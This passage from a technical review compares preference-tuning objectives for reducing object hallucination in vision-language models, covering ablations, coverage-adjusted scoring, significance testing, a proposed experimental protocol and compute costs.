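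For both models, the gain was largest in the random part of POPE and smallest in the adversarial part. If the image term had mainly weakened the language prior, one would expect the reverse. The term's effect overlaps with an anchor's, so separating the two requires a run with DPO and an anchor.

The rejected answers already reflect the wrong image, so DPO could in principle have learned from that contrast. But unlike reversed pairs, these pairs always reject the filled-in answer, and the wording can also show which answer that is. In one example, the chosen answer mentions cars parked along the edge of a football field, and the rejected answer mentions "chairs parked along the edge". A model can recognise the second phrase as odd without using the image. This may be why DPO gained so little and left room for the image term to help.

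*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out the anchor, but it adds three terms to DPO at once. The first is an image-contrastive term that uses a copy of the image with diffusion noise. The second gives extra weight to the segments that differ between the chosen and rejected answers, and the third works on individual tokens. The two text terms are generic because they use only the real image.

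The segment term adds a second DPO loss that scores each answer by a weighted average of its tokens' log-probabilities, in which changed tokens count more. If an answer has 20 tokens, 2 of which changed, and the extra weight on each changed token is 5, the total weight is $20 + 5 \times 2 = 30$. The changed tokens account for 12 of that, or 40%, instead of the 10% they would have with equal weights. This concentrates training on the corrected words without comparing images.

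The token term uses the KL divergence between the reference and tuned models' next-token predictions, added up along each answer. Writing $D(y)$ for that sum and sg for a stop-gradient, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \text{sg}\big(\beta D(y_w)\big) - \beta D(y_l).$$

Only the right-hand part affects training. As printed, minimising this term increases $D(y_l)$, which moves the model away from the reference on rejected answers. This adds to DPO's pressure on those answers rather than limiting it, so anyone reusing the method should check the sign in the released code.

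Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B and Muffin-13B on 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V. On Object HalBench, CHiP's hallucination rate was 55.5% lower than DPO's for LLaVA and 52.7% lower for Muffin, in relative terms. If these figures refer to the answer-level rate, DPO cut the untuned models' rates by about 22% and 39%, and CHiP cut them by about 65% and 71%. The improvement over DPO is large, but CHiP combines an image term with two text terms, so the result isn't evidence for the image term alone.

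Fu and colleagues motivate CHiP with a plot of the models' internal representations for 150 images, each with a true and a hallucinated description. The images lie closer to their true descriptions and farther from the hallucinated ones after CHiP than after DPO. This is consistent with CHiP making better use of images, but its segment and token terms could also help separate true descriptions from false ones.

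### Where the results agree and conflict

Five ablations measure what each term adds when the other is already present. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object. For SymMPO, the image comparison is the reversed-pair loss.

| Method and base model | Adding the image comparison | Adding the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO, Bunny-3B | −13.3 | −7.3 |
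| Modality-fair optimization, LLaVA-1.5-7B | −8.5 | −3.5 |
| IRIS, LLaVA-1.5-7B | −10.6 | −1.5 |
| OPA-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| SymMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | +1.4 | −2.1 |

In the top three rows, the image comparison clearly reduced invented objects and contributed more than the anchor. Adding only an anchor to DPO had little effect, lowering the rate by 4.0 points for Bunny and raising it by 1.3 for IRIS and 1.7 for OPA-DPO. For long descriptions, these results weigh against replacing the image term with an anchor.

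OPA-DPO and SymMPO are the exceptions. In both studies, DPO without an image term had already lowered the rate to about 13%, which left less room for improvement but also shows that an image term is not always necessary to reach a low rate. The difference may come from the preference pairs. Both studies built their answers from the tuned model's own output, which a stronger model corrected or rewrote. IRIS also used the model's own answers and still depended heavily on its image term, but it ranked those answers mostly by the model's own probabilities, which may have given less accurate preferences.

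The case for a generic loss is stronger on short questions. Reduced SymMPO matched mDPO in all four of Deng and colleagues' settings, and the nearly generic version of SymMPO matched it on AMBER in Liu and colleagues' study. But both studies used a second image with its own correct answer, and in Deng and colleagues' data the preferred answer for one image was the rejected answer for the other. The results therefore support replacing the image-contrastive term when the data contain such images, but not removing contrasting images altogether.

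The advantage of mDPO over DPO was also smaller on the stronger base model. With synthetic images, it was 1.32 points on Interleave and 0.73 on OneVision. With edited images, it was 1.62 and 0.16. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the strongest results for the image term came from Bunny and LLaVA-1.5, which are older and weaker. On the newer InternVL3, Huang and colleagues found a generic loss that improved on DPO, but they did not compare it with an image-contrastive baseline.

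## Running and scoring a fair comparison

Most of the ablations above measure a loss term's effect by the share of answers that contain an invented object. That share depends on how many objects the model mentions as well as on how accurate it is. Suppose each mention has a 5% chance of being invented, regardless of the others. An answer with ten mentions then has a 40% chance of containing an invented object, and an answer with seven has a 30% chance. A model that only cut its mentions from ten to seven would appear to improve by ten points, as much as Bunny did when the image term was added to DPO.

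### How much of a gain comes from saying less

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that change how a trained model generates its answers. When hallucination fell, the models usually mentioned fewer real objects too (the two rates correlated at 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER). They call this risk suppression. None of the six methods involves training, so preference tuning needed a separate test.

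In November 2026, Lee ran a fair comparison of four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B for *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026). All four were trained with DPO-style losses and differ mainly in their preference pairs. RLAIF-V's pairs come from AI feedback, CHAIR-DPO's from a reward based on CHAIR, CSR's from the model's own scores adjusted by CLIP, and HA-DPO's from rejected answers with inserted hallucinations. Each model described 500 COCO images.

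| Model | Invented mentions | Object coverage | Kinds of object per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

Every tuned version hallucinated less than the untuned model but also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. None was clearly better than the untuned model on an F1 score that combines this coverage with the accuracy of the distinct objects named.

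Lee then measured how much of the improvement the untuned model could reproduce by stopping earlier. A language model finishes an answer by generating an end token, and adding a constant $b$ to that token's score makes it stop sooner. If the model always picks the most likely token, the new caption is the old one cut at the earliest step $t$ where

$$\log p_t(\text{end}) + b \;\ge\; \max_{v \neq \text{end}} \log p_t(v).$$

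For example, if the end token has a log-probability of −3.0 after a sentence and the best alternative has −0.5, any $b$ of at least 2.5 ends the caption there. One set of captions is therefore enough to plot a full curve of hallucination against coverage without running the model again.

At RLAIF-V's level of coverage, the shortened captions had a rate of about 7.7%, so stopping early reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement without any training. It also reproduced 77% of CHAIR-DPO's improvement and 86% of CSR's. On another 500 COCO images, the shares were 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. HA-DPO had no measurable gain left at equal coverage. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage, early stopping reproduced just 20% of its gain.

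Controlling for answer length would have missed most of this, because the tuned captions stay long but name fewer kinds of object. Matching the number of words reproduced at most 24% of any version's gain on the COCO images. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, they recovered no more than 9% of their lost coverage on those images, because at least 94% of the added mentions repeated something already named. Repetition also makes the mention-level rate look better, since naming the same dog four times counts as four correct mentions. Scoring distinct objects avoids this problem by counting the dog once.

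RLAIF-V's remaining gain seems to involve the image. Lee compared how far tuning had lowered the log-probability of invented and real objects in the untuned model's captions. For RLAIF-V, the drop was larger for invented objects by 4.21 with the correct image and by 0.85 with a swapped one. The other three versions showed no such dependence on the image. This is only one checkpoint, but it suggests that a DPO-style loss can teach a model to use the image more if the preference pairs are suitable.

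Lee's remedy adds the missing objects back after generation. If the untuned model's caption names an object that the tuned model's caption omits, and the untuned model was confident enough about it, the method appends a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." On the second set of images, this raised RLAIF-V's coverage from 66.4% to 79.2%, close to the untuned model's 80.1%. But the share of distinct objects that were invented rose from 8.4% to 21.6%, against 26.9% for the untuned model, and more than half of the appended objects were not in the image. The remedy needs only one extra caption per image, but it undoes most of the reduction in invented objects. Checking each candidate against the image before adding it would be an obvious next step.

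Yes/no benchmarks have a similar problem. RLAIF-V tuning lowered the share of "yes" answers on the random POPE questions from 40.6% to 33.5%, and accuracy from 88.4% to 82.8%. Lee shifted the untuned model's answers towards "no" until its share of "yes" answers matched each tuned version's, and this reproduced that version's accuracy to within 0.8 points. A fair comparison should therefore report the share of "yes" answers with each POPE score.

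The study covers only objects, using one older base model and one prompt. None of the four versions had an image-contrastive term. Nobody seems to have applied the early-stopping comparison to mDPO or to DPO with an anchor.

### Coverage in studies that compare objectives

Another November 2026 study compares plain DPO with variants that take account of how serious each hallucination is. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,386 public preference pairs or on filtered versions of them. HSA-DPO weights the rejected answer's log-probability by the severity of its errors. The other variant asks for a larger gap when the errors are severe:

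$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta - \lambda \bar S)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in log-probability changes, $\bar S$ is the severity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$. For this variant, two AI judges also checked the pairs, and LLaVA rewrote chosen answers that both had rejected. The judges worked either from instructions alone or with two examples added.

| Training | Object HalBench: with an invented object | AMBER: with a hallucination | AMBER: object coverage |
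|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 35.9% | 51.7% |
| DPO | 37.7% | 25.2% | 49.9% |
| HSA-DPO | 38.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% |
| Severity margin, judges without examples | 36.0% | 25.5% | 49.6% |
| Severity margin, judges with examples | 40.3% | 26.9% | 50.4% |

All four tuned models hallucinate less on AMBER and have slightly lower coverage, and plain DPO does about as well as the rest. This is unsurprising for the margin variant, because with $\beta = 0.1$ even the most severe error shifts the expression inside the sigmoid by only 0.05, which changes DPO's starting weight from 0.500 to 0.512. Any real difference between DPO and this variant probably comes from the filtered data. Alqahtani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the margin from that of the filtering, and they report no repeated runs or confidence intervals.

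The drop in coverage is modest here. By the counting method used earlier for AMBER, DPO avoided about 1.6 invented objects for every 100 real ones present, but left out 1.8 more real ones. On Bunny, mDPO reduced coverage further, from 75.6% before tuning to 67.4%, so it left out 8.2 more real objects while avoiding about 4.7 invented ones. Some of mDPO's lead over DPO on descriptions may therefore come from leaving objects out.

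Results from other models suggest that an image term need not have such a large downside. Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025), in *LPOI*, retrained DPO and mDPO on the same data to compare them with their own method, which ranks a series of images with more and more of one object masked.

| Base model | AMBER, with a hallucination: untuned / DPO / mDPO | AMBER, object coverage: untuned / DPO / mDPO |
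|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.9% / 33.7% / 27.5% | 49.8% / 53.2% / 52.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30.2% / 31.8% / 25.0% | 51.0% / 54.3% / 52.6% |
| Idefics2-8B | 7.6% / 8.1% / 6.2% | 36.5% / 37.4% / 37.7% |

After mDPO, all three models hallucinated less and mentioned more of the objects than they did before tuning. Saying less therefore cannot explain the gains, although the anchor could explain part of them. The Idefics2 row also shows why hallucination rates alone are a poor way to compare different base models. Before any tuning, Idefics2 hallucinated in far fewer descriptions than either LLaVA model did after mDPO, but it mentioned only 36.5% of the objects.

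### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so a rate measured on it has a sampling error. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ measured on $n$ items each, treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A difference of about two standard errors is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table shows the formula's results for the Bunny ablation, with $n = 96$ for MMHalBench and $n = 300$ for Object HalBench.

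| Runs compared | Benchmark | Rates | Standard error of difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mDPO | MMHalBench | 56%, 42% | 7.1 points | 2.0 |
| DPO, DPO and anchor | MMHalBench | 56%, 53% | 7.2 points | 0.4 |
| DPO, mDPO | Object HalBench | 44.3%, 27.0% | 3.8 points | 4.5 |
| DPO, DPO and image term | Object HalBench | 44.3%, 34.3% | 4.0 points | 2.5 |
| DPO, DPO and anchor | Object HalBench | 44.3%, 40.3% | 4.0 points | 1.0 |

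The image term's effect on Object HalBench is probably real for these two trained models. The effect of the anchor alone could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an effect of ten points, so they don't show that the anchor does nothing.

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, since both models answer the same questions. A paired test uses only the questions where one model invents an object and the other doesn't. Of 300 answers, about 133 contain an invented object after DPO and 121 after DPO with an anchor. Suppose the models differ on 60 questions, with DPO worse on 36 and better on 24. The standard error falls to 2.6 points, and the difference between the models is 1.6 standard errors. If they differ on only 30 questions, split 21 to 9, the difference is 2.2 standard errors. The published averages are the same in both cases, so researchers need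 to release the score for every answer.

Without those scores, the paired standard error can be estimated with a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For the anchor on Object HalBench, that gives 2.9 points instead of 4.0, so the difference is 1.4 standard errors. The rule comes mostly from coding and mathematics benchmarks, so it is only a rough guide here.

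Averaging several answers to each question also makes smaller differences detectable. In Wang's example with 164 coding questions, the smallest significant difference is 11 points for an unpaired test, 8 for a paired test, and 2 to 4 for a paired test with averaging.

None of this covers the randomness of training. The same objective can produce a better or worse model depending on the order of the examples and other random choices. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between training runs and each objective gets $k$ runs, training adds $2\sigma^2/k$ to the squared standard error. With $\sigma = 2$ points, this alone gives a standard error of 2.8 points for single runs and 1.6 points for three runs each. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons three times, which is rare in this literature.

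Repeating the evaluation of one tuned model does not show how much results vary between tuning runs. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) reports the variation over five sets of sampled answers from one tuned model. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B with three random seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points, but warns that such runs miss the largest source of error because they keep the questions fixed.

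Showing that two objectives match takes more data than showing that they differ. The confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside a margin small enough to ignore, say three points. At a hallucination rate of 25%, Wang's rule gives a 95% interval of about ±4.9 points with the 300 images in Object HalBench and ±1.5 with 3,000, not counting variation from training. Object HalBench therefore cannot establish a match within three points, even if both models score the same.

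The judge adds its own errors. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports a manual check of MMHalBench that disagreed with GPT-4's ratings in about 20% of the cases examined. If a judge mislabelled 20% of truthful answers and 20% of hallucinated ones, a true difference of 14 points would appear as 8.4. Judges also change between studies, so the same version of the same judge should score every run. *SHIELD* (2025) had to re-score its baseline because the original GPT-4 version was no longer current, and Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 on HallusionBench to save money.

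### A protocol

The missing experiment would vary the anchor, the image-contrastive term and the source of the answers independently. That gives eight combinations.

1. **Choose one current base model and one public set of preference pairs.** A recent open model such as Qwen3-VL-8B would show whether the results for Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 still hold. Before any tuning, check with a text-only classifier that the wording does not give away the preferred answer.

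2. **Build a self-generated version of the same set.** Keep the images and questions, sample new answers from the base model, and use the same checker to label both sets. Otherwise a difference in label quality will look like an effect of who wrote the answers. The risk is considerable. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on its own answers with two kinds of label. Labels based on the final answer lowered its average on three benchmarks of diagrams, charts and reasoning from 81.1 to 75.8, while labels from a checklist written for each question raised it to 82.7.

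3. **Train all eight combinations.** With each answer source, run DPO alone, DPO with an anchor, DPO with an image term, and DPO with both. Use at least three training seeds for each.

4. **Give every run a twin with swapped images.** Assign each pair another pair's image after the answers and labels are final, and make the altered image from the swapped one. A twin without images would work for DPO and the anchor, but an image term has nothing to compare if there is no image.

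5. **Spend the same effort on tuning each combination.** Try the same number of settings for each and select them on separate images. The image runs can use some of their trials on the type of altered image, and the anchor runs on the anchor's weight. A heavier anchor matters because the image term also pushes up the chosen answer. Identical settings, as in Liu and colleagues' study, are simpler but can favour whichever objective suits them.

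6. **Score long descriptions of about 3,000 labelled images that were not used in training.** Report the answer-level and distinct-object hallucination rates together with coverage, the number of words and the number of distinct objects. Compare each run with the base model's early-stopping curve. Add questions about attributes and relations, and give the share of "yes" answers for yes/no tests.

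7. **Name the main comparisons in advance and test them in pairs.** Eight combinations allow 28 pairwise comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if all the objectives were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for this and can resample whole groups of related items, such as several questions about one image. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors.

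Crossing the terms also makes better use of the runs. In the Bunny ablation, the anchor's effect on Object HalBench averages 5.7 points over the runs with and without the image term, with a standard error of about 2.8 even when the runs are treated as independent. This average is about two standard errors from zero, whereas the anchor's effect on plain DPO was only one standard error from zero. The interaction is 3.3 points with a standard error of 5.5, so the experiment leaves unclear whether the two terms reinforce each other.

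The results should be compared at equal coverage, with the three-point margin fixed beforehand.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| DPO with an anchor stays within the margin of DPO with both terms, for both answer sources | A generic term can replace the image term |
| The image term lowers hallucination by more than the margin with both answer sources, but not in the swapped twins | The image term adds something that generic terms do not |
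| The image term helps with the public answers but not with self-generated ones | Better pairs can replace the image term |
| The image term helps as much in the swapped twins | Its benefit comes from extra training pressure, not from matching answers to images |
| No run does better than the early-stopping curve | The gains come from saying less |

If a generic run matches the image run but does no better than the same generic run with swapped images, its gain came from the text. That gain would still be useful if the only goal is fewer hallucinations on similar questions, but it gives little reason to expect the model to make better use of unfamiliar images.

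### What each run costs

For each preference pair, DPO runs the model being trained on two sequences, the chosen and the rejected answer. The frozen reference model processes the same two, but its outputs never change, so they can be computed once before training. An anchor reuses the chosen answer's reward, so it needs no further pass. In text-only tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Cho and colleagues found nearly identical training times for DPO, DPO-Positive, DPO with a log-likelihood term and Bounded-DPO.

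An image term adds the chosen answer under the altered image.

| Objective | Sequences per pair, model in training | Sequences per pair, reference model | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 2 | None |
| DPO and anchor | 2 | 2 | None |
| DPO and image term | 3 | 3 | One altered image |
| DPO, image term and anchor | 3 | 3 | One altered image |

The image term adds roughly 50% to the computation. Crops take almost no computation to make, while edited or synthetic images need a separate image model. Swapped twins need no new data, but they double the number of training runs.

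Memory can be a tighter limit than time. *AD4EDU* (2026), a study of audio descriptions for university lectures, trained models with images and matching text-only versions on a 24 GB graphics card. DPO fitted in memory for all seven text-only versions but only two of the versions with images, because it processes the preferred and rejected answers together. Shrinking the images to save memory would have made the two kinds of version incomparable.

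Using self-generated pairs shifts extra computation to building the dataset. Yu, Hong and colleagues' method has a judge score each sampled answer against a checklist three times, then takes the median score for each item. Sampling eight answers to each of 10,000 questions means generating 80,000 answers and running the judge 240,000 times. The checklists can be reused with another base model, but the answers must be generated and scored again.

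A university group could run the whole experiment. *Metis-SPECS* (2025) reports that DPO on 9,155 examples with Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 2.6 hours on eight GPUs, or 21 GPU-hours. Eight combinations with their twins and three seeds make 48 runs. If half of these runs take 50% longer, all 48 need about 1,250 GPU-hours for one pass through a dataset of that size. Trying six settings for each combination on a third of the data adds about 420 GPU-hours. The total is roughly nine days on eight GPUs, plus the time to build the pairs and score the answers.
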